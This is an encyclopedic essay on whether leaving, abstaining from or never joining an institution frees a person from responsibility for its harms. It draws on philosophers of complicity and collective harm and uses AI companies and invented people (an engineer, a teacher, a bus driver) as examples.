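# Whether opting out of powerful institutions removes responsibility for what they do to society

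## What opting out is and what being responsible means

Opting out of an institution means choosing to leave it, not to join it, or to withdraw from the public life around it. Some people opt out because they think the institution is harming society, and some of them believe that opting out ends their responsibility for the harm. Moral and political philosophers have long asked whether they are right. The political theorist Hannah Arendt asked this about people who retreated into private life under the Nazis. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, asked a similar question about shoppers whose clothes come from sweatshops. The same question now arises about the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people refuse to work for these companies or use their products, and many more have never dealt with them.

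No single answer fits all of these people, because they stand outside institutions in different ways and because the word "responsible" has several meanings.

### Ways of being outside

Exit is leaving an institution one has belonged to, worked for or bought from. The term comes from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, who contrasted exit with voice, the attempt to change an institution by complaint, argument, votes or pressure. A driver who thinks a manufacturer's cars are dangerous can buy another make, or can join other customers in pressing the firm to build safer ones. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short teaching summary of Hirschman's argument from Tufts University, lists among the effects of exit that people who leave a group stop being complicit in its actions. Complicity is responsibility for one's own part in a wrong that others mainly commit. The summary's claim covers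 only the time after people leave, so they may still be responsible for what they did before. People who leave an institution can also still be affected by it. Parents who move their children from a failing public school to a private one still live in the city where the public school educates most of the children.

Abstention means never joining, using or dealing with an institution. It differs from exit mainly in that someone who abstains has no time inside the institution to account for. Abstention is still something a person does, although an observer may see nothing happening. A vegetarian abstains from meat, but someone who lives where nobody sells meat only goes without it.

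Withdrawing from public life goes further than breaking with one firm or party. A person stops voting, arguing and attending meetings, and keeps to family, friends and work. One form of this was called "inner emigration", in which people stayed in their country but retreated from its public affairs into what Arendt described as "an interior life" (quoted in Herzog, *Hannah Arendt's Concept of Responsibility*). Someone who withdraws like this may still buy from the institutions that others boycott.

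Some people are outside an institution without having chosen to be. They never had the offer, the money or the training, or the question never came up. They have not opted out, though an observer could easily think they had. The Tufts summary describes the opposite case, people who can neither leave a group nor speak up within it, and treats their situation as a sign of oppression.

A person can opt out silently or publicly. An engineer who resigns has opted out whether she mentions only family reasons or publishes a letter about her employer's conduct, but in publishing the letter she also uses voice. Opting out publicly and giving one's reasons is called declared refusal.

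### Five meanings of "responsible"

In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity of the word "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for the passengers' safety because that was his job, and responsible in a different sense for the loss of the ship. Hart distinguished four senses, which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Joel Feinberg identified ten or eleven at about the same time. Vincent (2011), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, settles on six and traces several common kinds of dispute to confusion among them. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits both men with showing that writers on the subject often misunderstood one another, and sometimes mixed different senses in their own arguments, so that improbable claims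 went unnoticed.

Five senses of "responsible" bear on opting out, and one example can illustrate all of them. A water pipe bursts one January night on the third floor of an apartment building, and the water ruins two flats below. Each flat has a different owner, and the owners run the building through an association. In the morning everyone wants to know who is responsible.

**Causal responsibility** for the flood means having helped cause it. Frost, corrosion and the third-floor owner, who turned off the heating before going on holiday, all did. Frost is not at fault, and the owner may not be either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If that person had no reason to expect an explosion, they still helped cause it but may not be to blame.

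**Blame responsibility** is being open to blame for something past. It normally requires some control over what happened and some knowledge of the danger, or at least a fair chance of knowing. The neighbours have good reason to blame the third-floor owner if a plumber had told the owner in November that the pipe would not survive a hard frost, but not if the pipe ran behind a wall and nobody knew it was there. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, gives the example of a party host who demands to know who is responsible after a guest knocks over an expensive vase. The host wants to know whose fault it was, rather than what physically made the vase fall. According to Tognazzini, perhaps the most common view, which descends from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, is that to be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. On this view, anger at the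 owner who ignored the plumber is fitting, while anger at the owner who knew nothing is understandable but misdirected.

**Liability** is owing payment, repair or compensation, whether or not one is to blame. The building's rules might require each owner to pay for damage from the pipes in their flat, however careful they have been. Lawyers call this strict liability, and Young illustrates it with a case very close to the flood, in which one person's property accidentally damages another's. Young's phrase "liability model" is broader, since it covers the whole practice of finding out who was at fault as well as who must pay.

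**Forward-looking responsibility** is a duty to help put something right, whether or not one is to blame for it. If a pipe bursts at night, a neighbour with the key to the basement ought to shut off the water, even if the pipe belongs to someone else. In the following weeks, someone ought to see to the other old pipes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) notes that philosophers also call this remedial responsibility, and that they disagree about whether it should fall on those who caused the harm or those best able to deal with it.

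The difference in time matters a good deal to Young. A robbery or an oil spill is over by the time anyone looks for the culprit, but sweatshops will go on harming people until somebody changes how the clothing trade works. Young thinks shoppers share a duty to change it because their purchases help to sustain it. Shoppers who hear about the factories often reply that they have nothing to do with them, and that the owners and managers are to blame. Young agrees that blaming the shoppers is usually out of place, but rejects their claim that they have nothing to do with the factories.

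**Political responsibility** is answerability for what one's political community does. People owe it because they are members, even if they did nothing wrong. Suppose the owners' association voted five years ago to put off replacing the pipes, and one owner argued against the delay and lost. If the tenants downstairs, who had no vote, demand an explanation, the dissenter still owes them one, along with the other owners. Herzog similarly concludes from Arendt's work that once a government is in office, citizens who voted against it are as responsible for its policy as those who voted for it.

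This does not make the dissenter guilty of anything. In *Collective Responsibility*, Arendt (1987) insists that guilt is strictly personal, always singles someone out, and is lost when spread over a whole people: "Where all are guilty, nobody is." The apartment building is an imperfect model because an owner can sell and leave the association, while Arendt, in a passage Herzog quotes, has in mind membership in a group "which no voluntary act of mine can dissolve".

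These kinds of responsibility affect one another. Tognazzini points out that a person who turns out not to have caused a harm may escape blame and legal penalty, and that neglecting the duties of a role can bring blame for the results. The neighbour with the basement key had no part in the burst, but if that neighbour hears the water, understands what it is and goes back to sleep, the downstairs owners will have reason to blame the neighbour too.

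### Why one question becomes several

Suppose the third-floor owner heard the plumber's warning in November, did nothing, sold the flat in December without mentioning it, and was living in another city when the pipe burst. The former owner no longer has a key, so the duty to shut off the water falls to someone else, and the former owner shares no responsibility for what the association decides next. The buyer may get the bill, at least at first, depending on the contract and local law. But the sale did not undo the neglect, and keeping quiet about the pipe was a further wrong.

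By contrast, another person viewed the same flat in December, disliked how the association ran the building, and bought elsewhere. That person caused nothing, owes nothing and has no vote to answer for. But if they had walked past on the night of the flood and seen water coming through a ceiling, they would still have had some reason to ring the doorbell.

"Can I avoid responsibility by opting out?" is therefore at least five questions, and the answers may differ between someone who left and someone who never joined. Arguments go wrong when they treat a conclusion about one kind of responsibility as a conclusion about another. "I left, so it isn't my fault, so it isn't my problem" moves from blame to forward-looking responsibility, and that second step needs its own argument. It is just as common to make the opposite mistake and conclude that everyone is guilty because everyone has some duty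 to help.

Opting out is also an act, and other people can ask for the reasons behind it. Gardner calls the ability to answer such a request "basic responsibility", and allows two kinds of answer. Someone who offers a justification claims to have had good enough reasons for acting. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was not justified, but claims that the fear, anger or confusion behind it was. An engineer who says they resigned because the work was doing harm is offering a justification. One who admits that staying to argue would have been better, but says they had good reason to fear the managers, is offering an excuse.

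### Three people and the AI industry

These questions matter especially for AI companies because a few of them now reach a very large number of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 29, 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people in the world. The company launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and CTV News reported that it had passed one billion active users less than four years later. Use is also heavily concentrated. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said people spent four times as much time on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, though this is the company's own figure and covers only consumer apps.

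The same figures imply that most people in the world do not use OpenAI's products in a given week. Some of them refuse on principle, and presumably far more have never thought about it. The technology can still affect them. An employer can use a language model to sort job applications without asking the applicants, and a school can change its exams for every pupil because some use chatbots.

Three invented people illustrate the main ways of being outside an institution. The first, an example of exit, is an engineer who spent several years helping to train an AI firm's models, came to believe that the firm was seriously harming society, and resigned. The firm carried on, and the engineer's earlier work is still part of what it sells.

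The second example, of abstention, is a schoolteacher who refuses to use AI. Colleagues plan lessons and draft reports with it, and the school would be happy for the teacher to do the same. The teacher has thought about it, objects to what the AI companies are doing, and has never opened an account.

The third drives a city bus. The driver has never worked for an AI firm or used a chatbot, but has never decided against doing either, and so has not opted out. The driver has no settled opinion of the industry and would be surprised to be thought responsible for it. This makes the driver a useful comparison, because if the driver bears some kind of responsibility for what AI does to society, then being outside the industry is not enough to escape it.

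The grounds that could make any of the three responsible are separate from the kind of responsibility they would have. Philosophers have proposed several grounds, and five matter most here. A person may have contributed to what an institution does, as the engineer did. They may have failed to act when they could have. They may belong to a group that is answerable for the outcome, such as a profession or a country. They may benefit from the outcome without having worked for it. Finally, a social structure may connect them to the people who suffer, as Young thinks it connects shoppers to garment workers. Young calls the wrong in such cases structural injustice, meaning serious disadvantage that arises when many people act within accepted rules, with no single culprit.

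Young presents responsibility through social connection as a new kind of responsibility, distinct from liability. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) objects that social connection is only a new ground for holding people responsible. If the objection is right, a connection through a social structure could in principle support blame or a demand for compensation, as well as a duty to help.

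## Complicity: taking part in what an institution does

An engineer who trains models for an AI firm contributes to what the firm does, and contribution is the most familiar reason to hold someone responsible. But if the firm does wrong, the main wrongdoers are the people who decide what to build and how to sell it. The engineer, who does not run the firm, is at most complicit.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin wrote a book on complicity. Their summary of it, also called *On complicity and compromise* (2017), separates complicity from a graver kind of involvement and a lighter one. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution, which helps or could help someone else to do wrong. People who commit a wrong jointly are more than complicit, since each bears full responsibility for it. People who pardon a wrong that is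 over, and sometimes those who merely look away from one, are less than complicit, because they add nothing to it.

Other philosophers define complicity differently, and the definition affects how much responsibility a person can escape by opting out. The differences show up when an institution keeps using someone's work after they leave, receives money from their taxes, or sells them a product.

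### Taking part on purpose

In February 1945, Allied bombers set fire to the German city of Dresden and killed tens of thousands of people. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if one crew had stayed on the ground. Any airman could truthfully say that he made no difference. The philosopher Christopher Kutz (2010) argues in *Complicitous Accountability* that each airman is still accountable for the firebombing because he took part in it intentionally.

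Kutz calls the relevant state of mind a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, breaks this into two conditions: the members of the group must have roughly the same goal, and each must voluntarily do something aimed at reaching it. Loading bombs is enough, even if the airman does not want Dresden to burn and flies only because he fears a dishonourable discharge.

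Kutz derives from this his Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Under its first half, I answer for what other people do on the basis that I intentionally take part in their wrong, or in the harm they cause. Under its second half, I answer for whatever we do together, "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz recognises that this conflicts with two principles that many people find obvious: that I answer only for harm I made a difference to, and that I answer only for events I could control.

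Being accountable in Kutz's sense means more than being open to blame. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an essay on his book, the airman ought to feel regret, remember what happened, examine himself and perhaps work for peace with Germany after the war. Someone who spent the war at home in Iowa has no such tie to the firestorm.

If the airman refuses to fly again, he has no part in the next raid, but he is still accountable for Dresden. If one of his bombs has a delayed fuse and explodes three days later, when he is already under arrest for disobeying orders, he is accountable for that too, because the explosion is part of the raid he joined. The engineer who resigned is in a similar position for as long as the firm uses models the engineer helped to train. The engineer has no part in a product that the firm starts from scratch after the resignation, though the line is hard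 to draw in practice because developers reuse data, tools and code from one model to the next.

Many employees would reply that they never joined the larger project and only did their own jobs. Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines, and Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory is funded by the US Defense Department. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the department's project, and that she cannot plausibly see it any other way. Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She would ask whether Miriam's innocent description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution that defines the job. Her main example is Konrad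 Morgen, a judge in the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. If complicity comes from holding a role, resigning matters a good deal because it gives up the role, but the person is still complicit for the years they held it.

Kutz's principle may also make insiders accountable for too much. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith imagines a man called Manu who clears picnickers off a field by kicking their plates and spitting in their salad, so that his workmates can play rugby there. Under Kutz's wording, the players seem accountable for this because Manu acted in pursuit of their shared goal, but that is hard to believe. By the same reasoning, the engineer would be accountable for every lie a salesman told on the firm's behalf. Lawford-Smith suggests holding members accountable for what the group does together, but not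 for everything each member does to help.

Outsiders pose the opposite difficulty. Katz describes Carla, who buys a dress from a chain called Big Box after learning that child slaves made it. She wants the dress and is not trying to help Big Box make a profit or to join its other customers in keeping up demand, so she has no participatory intention. The same is true of someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, and of a taxpayer whose government buys AI services. Lawson (2013) would extend Kutz's principle to everyone who participates knowingly, whether or not they intend to contribute to the collective harm. That would cover Carla and perhaps the well-informed taxpayer, but it would lose much of the distinction between joining a project and knowing that one's money supports it.

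### Complicity by degrees

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, do not require a joint project. For them, someone is complicit who contributes, or might contribute, to another's wrong. How much blame the act deserves depends on four factors:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- how far the accomplice is responsible for contributing, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and whether they knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing and that the thing was wrong;
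- how large the contribution is;
- how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

Lawford-Smith divides the third factor into six parts: how central the act is to the wrong, how close the act is to the wrong, whether anyone can reverse the act, whether it is one of a series, whether the accomplice helped make the plan, and how far the accomplice and the wrongdoer respond to each other.

In symbols, as printed in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, the formula is:

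CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blameworthiness of the complicit act, and RF, BF, CF and SP are the factors for responsibility, badness, contribution and shared purpose. Responsibility appears in both terms of the formula, so without it there is no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but has zero blameworthiness. Shared purpose is added separately, so people can be to blame for helping with something they dislike. Their dislike doesn't reduce the blame, since Lepora and Goodin regard disapproval of wrongdoing as the moral default.

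The engineer's career can illustrate this with invented numbers. Badness and shared purpose run from 0 to 10, and responsibility and contribution from 0 to 1. In the early years, the engineer is keen on the firm's drive for growth and doesn't realise that the firm is harming society, but could have found out. In the last year, the engineer knows about the harm and is less keen on the drive for growth.

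| Period | RF | BF | CF | SP | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early years | 0.5 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Last year at the firm | 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| After resigning | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The score of zero applies only to what the engineer does after leaving. Lepora and Goodin's formula assesses acts, so leaving doesn't change the scores for earlier years. In this example the last year scores worst, even though the work was the same and the engineer's enthusiasm had faded, because by then the engineer knew about the harm. Someone who learns that an employer is doing serious harm therefore has a reason to act on it soon.

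The firm's continued use of the engineer's code does not raise the old scores. Lawford-Smith explains that the contribution factor measures what an act could have been expected to contribute, however things turn out. People who write training code for a company expect the company to keep it, so its long use belongs in the original score. If the engineer owned the rights to some of the code and could withdraw permission to use it, leaving that permission in place would be a further choice that the engineer would also be responsible for.

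The online summary gives the example of someone who helps plan a bank robbery but backs out before the day. That person is a full member of the conspiracy and complicit in the robbery, but is not one of the robbers. An engineer who helped set the firm's strategy and then left would be in much the same position.

If a former engineer contributes nothing to the firm but still cheers it on, with a shared-purpose score of 2, the formula as printed gives a complicity score of 2. Lepora and Goodin cannot intend this, because on their view someone who makes no contribution is not complicit at all. The formula must therefore apply only to acts that contribute something. Lawford-Smith reports that the contribution score runs from 0 to 100, and on that scale it would far outweigh shared purpose unless the other numbers changed too. The formula is useful for comparing one person's acts with one another,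 but much less useful for judging how guilty anyone is.

If the bus driver's income tax helps pay for a government contract with an AI firm, the driver makes a tiny contribution. But the law compels the payment, and the driver can hardly opt out without emigrating or breaking the law, so the responsibility factor is clearly close to zero, and so is the blame.

### Buying and using

There is disagreement about whether one customer's refusal changes what a company does, but Katz argues that a purchase can contribute to a wrong without making a difference to it. If a measure needs three votes to pass and gets four, no single vote was necessary, yet all four voters helped to pass it. In the same way, Carla helps to sustain the trade in slave-made dresses by buying one, but someone who takes a discarded dress from the dumpster behind the shop contributes nothing to it.

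People who use a chatbot without paying bear little resemblance to the person at the dumpster if the company trains its models on their conversations, shows them advertisements or cites how many of them there are when it raises money.

Katz accepts that a smaller contribution to a wrong carries less blame, so a tiny share in a terrible wrong may give only a weak reason not to buy. Suppose a well-made dress from a fair-trade shop costs three times as much, and Carla is a parent on a low income who is buying for her daughter's first day at school. Katz thinks that buying the cheap dress may not be wrong, all things considered. The case against Carla is stronger if she could easily afford the other dress. Katz strengthens it further by arguing that buying the cheap one in full knowledge of how it was made shows some disregard for the slaves, even if they never hear of it. Katz classes this as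 an offence, something less than a clear moral wrong.

Lawford-Smith judges consumers more severely. She expects them to score high on contribution, because most purchases are hard to undo and people make them again and again. This is in tension with her own view that a single purchase is rarely if ever central to the injustice. Her estimate is easier to reconcile with Katz's if hers covers years of shopping and Katz's covers the purchase of one dress.

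A customer who cancels a subscription to an AI service stops contributing through it, but the company keeps the earlier payments. The teacher in the first section never made any, but abstaining completely is difficult. Lawford-Smith points out that shoppers often cannot tell where goods come from or find acceptable alternatives, and she concludes that avoiding all complicity in labour injustice may be impossible or too much to ask. If so, people have no duty to avoid all complicity, only whatever duties follow from being complicit. The teacher might similarly find that the school's ordinary software has a language model built in.

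### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theologians have long classified accomplices mainly by whether they share the wrongdoer's intention. A person who helps and shares the wrongful intention cooperates formally, which is always wrong. A person who helps without sharing it cooperates materially, which can be permissible if the helper's own act is not wrong in itself and the helper has a serious enough reason for it.

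The reason must also be stronger when the wrong is worse or the help is closer to it. This second factor is the distinction between proximate and remote cooperation. A driver who takes robbers to a bank, knowing their plan, cooperates proximately in the robbery, while the mechanic who serviced the car a month earlier cooperates only remotely.

If the help makes no sense unless the helper shares the aim, theologians treat the cooperation as formal, whatever the helper says about their intentions. Kutz's answer to Miriam is very similar. Lepora and Goodin give intention a smaller role. They think a shared purpose adds to the blame but does not settle whether the act was permissible.

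Most engineers at AI firms do not want to harm society, so if their work contributes to harm, their cooperation is probably material, though it may still be proximate. If lonely people become dependent on chatbots, an engineer who tunes a model to keep them talking is much closer to that harm than one who maintains the payroll system. Paying taxes is remote cooperation, and taxpayers have a strong reason for it, since their taxes also pay for hospitals and roads. Most purchases are remote as well, but the reasons for them range from necessity to mild convenience.

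Resigning ends cooperation of either kind. Theologians judge past cooperation by whether the reason for it was good enough at the time. An engineer with a family to support, whose job was only remotely connected to the harm, may have done nothing wrong by staying for several years. Some writers add that a person whose cooperation was permissible is free from blame but still liable, and so must do what they can to limit the harmful results. On that view, an engineer who left with a clear conscience but knows of a dangerous fault in the firm's product may still owe its users a warning.

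### Silence

None of this applies to the teacher who refuses to use AI and says nothing about it, because the teacher has joined no project, made no contribution and cooperated with nobody. Lepora and Goodin count silence as complicity only if it contributes to the wrong, as when criminals offend again because they know that a witness will not report them. The teacher's silence doesn't encourage an AI company that has never heard of the teacher.

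The silence could matter on the account Donohue (2021) gives in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*. In her example, a student named Agatha tells her roommate Brianna that she is going to cheat in an exam. Brianna hopes she won't, but nods along. Agatha would have cheated whatever Brianna said. Donohue still considers Brianna complicit, because Brianna failed in a duty concerning Agatha's thinking about what to do. These "deliberative duties" include speaking sincerely and taking reasonable care not to create or confirm false beliefs in others through one's conduct. Someone who neglects such a duty is complicit if the other person goes on to do the wrong in question. Brianna then bears part of the responsibility, though less than Agatha, and might owe any victims an apology or some repair.

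On this account, silence is complicity only when the person had a duty to speak. Donohue's later paper, *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, gives the example of Benedict, who sits on a corporation's board, knows that it is doing serious wrong, and tells neither his fellow directors nor the regulators nor the press. His position gives him the duty to speak. For people without such a role, Donohue draws on the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who defends a general duty to object to false or harmful statements. Lackey compares this duty to the duty of charity, which nobody has to perform on every occasion. The duty to object also depends on what others present are doing and on the speaker's social position.

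Donohue extends the account from silence to action. A getaway driver acts as though bank robbery is acceptable, so she does not need to say it. The message is less clear when people disagree about whether the activity is wrong. If Betsy thinks eating meat is wrong but drives a friend to collect a lunch with meat in it, Donohue thinks Betsy's complicity may depend on how close the two are and whether they usually discuss such things. Using a chatbot at work is more like driving the friend to lunch than driving the getaway car. Paying a compulsory tax conveys even less about what the taxpayer finds acceptable.

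Resigning may therefore not be enough for the engineer. An engineer who resigns "for family reasons" can leave colleagues and customers thinking that nothing was wrong, and someone with inside knowledge is more like Benedict than like a passer-by. But Donohue allows earlier conversations to count. If a woman has often told a friend why cheating on a spouse is wrong, she is not clearly complicit if she keeps quiet the next time the friend mentions an affair. An engineer who argued with the managers for a year and then left quietly has a similar defence, at least towards the managers. If the engineer once assured the public that a model was safe and no longer believes it, due care seems to require a correction, because people may still be relying on the assurance.

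The teacher's case depends on the occasion. If the head of the school proposes that a chatbot should mark the pupils' essays and asks the staff what they think, colleagues may reasonably take the teacher's silence to mean that the teacher has no objection. A declared refusal would prevent that. By staying silent, the teacher is complicit at most in the school's decision, which is much smaller than what the AI industry does to society. The bus driver, who has no view on AI and faces no such question, has no obvious duty to speak.

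One objection is that this duty asks too much of people. Donohue replies that it requires only reasonable care, just as homeowners are not responsible for every accident that might happen in their driveways. Another objection is that people cannot have a duty to say something useless. Donohue answers that we often cannot know that nobody will listen, that we should treat other people as capable of responding to reasons, and that some duties, such as keeping promises, hold even when no good comes of them. She admits that she has not argued for this at length.

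Another possibility is that Brianna is responsible only for her silence. Donohue raises this herself, and it has some force in the teacher's case, where it seems natural to say that the teacher should have spoken up but odd to add that the teacher shares in the school's wrong. One failure to object can also hardly make a person complicit every time the wrongdoer repeats the act, and Donohue acknowledges that she cannot easily explain why on her view. In 2021 she presented deliberative failure as one possible ground of complicity among several, but in the later paper she claims that all complicity consists in it. The earlier position is easier to accept, since the getaway driver seems complicit chiefly because she drove the car.

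### If everyone is complicit

If taxes, purchases and silence can all make people complicit, almost everyone is complicit. Critics can then object that the charge has lost its force, much as Arendt said of guilt spread over a whole people. Defining complicity this broadly might also discourage opting out, since a person who will be complicit anyway has less reason to give up a good job.

Lepora and Goodin reply that people can all be complicit without being equally so. Their example is the refugee camps that grew up after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when more than two million people fled the country. The armed forces that had carried out the genocide took control of the camps, diverted aid and sheltered behind the civilians. The aid organisations knew this and went on working. Lepora and Goodin judge that the agencies which set up the camps without separating soldiers from civilians made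 an essential contribution to the abuse, and that those which handed out food and water during a cholera epidemic made a far less central one. They also hold that complicity is sometimes the right choice. An organisation that pulled out would have stopped contributing to the abuse, but it would have abandoned people in extreme distress, and Lepora and Goodin do not think moral integrity required the organisations to leave.

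Katz would define complicity more narrowly. Katz says that a man in an online Nazi group whom the other members despise, and whose posts nobody reads, attempts complicity but does not achieve it, because nothing he writes could help the group. If acts with no possible effect counted as complicity, it would be hard to say what did not. But this narrower definition also excludes some of the silent bystanders whom Donohue wants to include.

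Williams (2018), in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, accepts that some complicity is unavoidable. His main example is climate change. People in rich countries cannot take an active part in society without relying on its energy systems, and by taking part they lend moral support to a way of life that does enormous harm, whether or not their own share makes a difference. Williams considers companies that hunt for the last deposits of fossil fuel more culpable than ordinary consumers, and he doubts that guilt, punishment or compensation are the right terms for the ordinary case. He also concedes that admitting complicity can turn into hand-wringing unless people are willing to take part in change. Complicity in this sense is close to what the first section called forward-looking responsibility. Resigning from one firm or cancelling one subscription would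 not end it, because it comes from living in the society that the firm helps to shape.

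## Whether one person's refusal changes the outcome

Kutz holds an airman accountable for the burning of Dresden even though the city would have burned without him. Many people who take part in something harmful would disagree, arguing that nobody can blame them for going along if refusing would have changed nothing.

In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the defence that refusing would not change the outcome. His main example, which resembles Bernard Williams's case of George the chemist, is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover remarks that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, and that few of us would take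 it seriously from them. He still thinks the defence is hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Written out in full, the scientist's defence has four premises:

1. If I refuse the job, someone else will take it.
2. That person will do as much harm in it as I would.
3. My refusal will have no other effects that matter.
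4. Taking the job is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.

The first three together imply that the outcome is the same either way, and the fourth then clears the scientist of wrongdoing.

The claim that someone else will take the job is often only partly true. The employer may hire someone who leaves similar work elsewhere, which still leaves one post in the field empty. Or the employer may have to offer higher pay and so hire fewer people.

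The premise that a replacement would do equal harm is also questionable. Employers generally hire the applicant they expect to do the work best, and if the work is harmful, the best applicant will probably do more harm than the runner-up. But an applicant could also do less harm than the runner-up. Glover imagines a scientist who takes the job to work as slowly as possible without getting fired. He doubts this would go well, because someone who lies at work every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

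Glover puts most weight on side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research. Refusing on principle may lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, whereas an applicant who failed to get the job would only complain about the shortage of jobs. The scientist can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. The effect on colleagues depends on their knowing why the scientist refused, which is a reason to state it openly.

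If someone as famous as Bertrand Russell refused, the effect could be very large, but Glover admits that most people have no such influence. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has almost no chance of other work, the side effects may favour taking the job.

Kutz would reject the fourth premise, and so would anyone who accepts what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle: evil may come into the world, but not through me. Glover is wary of this principle because someone who refuses in order to avoid doing wrong may leave other people worse off. Anyone who shares his worry needs to know how much a refusal changes.

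### Effects too small to notice

Sometimes nobody replaces the refuser, but the refuser's own share seems too small to count. Glover says we should first ask what kind of threshold is involved. An election has an absolute threshold, a sharp line between winning and losing, and a vote that doesn't carry a candidate over that line has no effect on who wins. A power shortage has only a discrimination threshold, the smallest difference people can perceive. Someone who runs a heater may lengthen the whole community's power cut by a hundredth of a second, which nobody notices, but each further heater makes the cut a little longer.

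Glover uses a story about bandits to show why effects too small to notice still matter. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits have moral doubts about doing it again, so one of them proposes a different method. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody can tell the difference that one bean makes, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit can say that no villager noticed what he took.

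Glover proposes a principle of divisibility to block this excuse. If a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it. He is inclined to make an exception when too few people act for the harm to become noticeable. Under this exception, one person who runs a heater while the rest of the country saves electricity does no harm, although the same act would be harmful if many others did it.

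The principle also covers what Glover calls spirals, in which the number of people doing something influences how many do it next. A small party that gains votes looks more worth voting for, and so gains more. Nobody would react differently to 8,341,692 votes than to 8,341,691, but each voter still contributes a share of the encouragement. A boycott can grow in the same way, though Glover warns that we seldom know where a spiral starts or how fast it will develop.

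Derek Parfit developed the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Kagan (2011) adapts one of his examples in *Do I Make a Difference?* A thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current too slightly for the victim to feel the change, but all thousand together cause agony. Parfit answers that harm can be imperceptible. Each torturer makes the victim slightly worse off, and small harms to many victims can add up to a serious wrong by one person.

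Kagan finds this plausible for some harms but not for pain, which is bad because of how it feels. He argues that the example is impossible as described. Suppose we ask the victim "Are you in pain?" after each switch is flipped. The answer is no with no switches on and yes with a thousand on. If no switch made a difference the victim could feel, the answer could never change. At least one switch must therefore make such a difference, and anyone who flips a switch runs some risk of flipping that one.

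The philosopher Julia Nefsky has disputed Kagan's claim that every such case contains a threshold. Parfit's argument that tiny contributions count avoids this objection because it doesn't require a threshold, but unlike Kagan's, it depends on there being pains that nobody feels.

### Thresholds and expected effects

Kagan's main example is a butcher who sells chickens from factory farms. The butcher doesn't phone the farm after every sale, but orders another crate of 25 whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases therefore seem to change nothing. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and the order is for 25 birds:

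expected effect = (1/25 × 25) + (24/25 × 0) = 1 chicken

If a seller orders goods in crates of N units, and one purchase in N triggers an order for a crate, the expected effect of a purchase is an order of one unit, whatever the size of the crate. Likewise, if one refusal in N triggers a cut of N units, the expected effect of a refusal is a cut of one unit.

Kagan then corrects a simplification. Whether a purchase changes the butcher's order depends on the day's total, not on who buys the 25th chicken, because if any earlier customer had gone without, the 25th purchase would have been the 24th. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer had any one of them not bought, but if 67 people buy one, no single purchase affects the order. A customer who doesn't know the total still has a 1 in 25 chance that it is a multiple of 25, so the expected effect of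 buying is still one chicken.

A customer who somehow knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day can expect their own purchase to have no effect. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to that purchase, unless it encourages others to buy.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that real customers can often expect a single purchase to have almost no effect on production, because they know that supply chains contain slack. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, but the chance that sales will come to exactly 18,001 is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

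Budolfson thinks meat is similar. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food, and this waste absorbs small changes in sales before they affect farms. The buffer can be small as long as it is reliable. He compares the customer to a voter who knows that one candidate has a safe lead. He adds that many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, and pay little attention to small changes in price.

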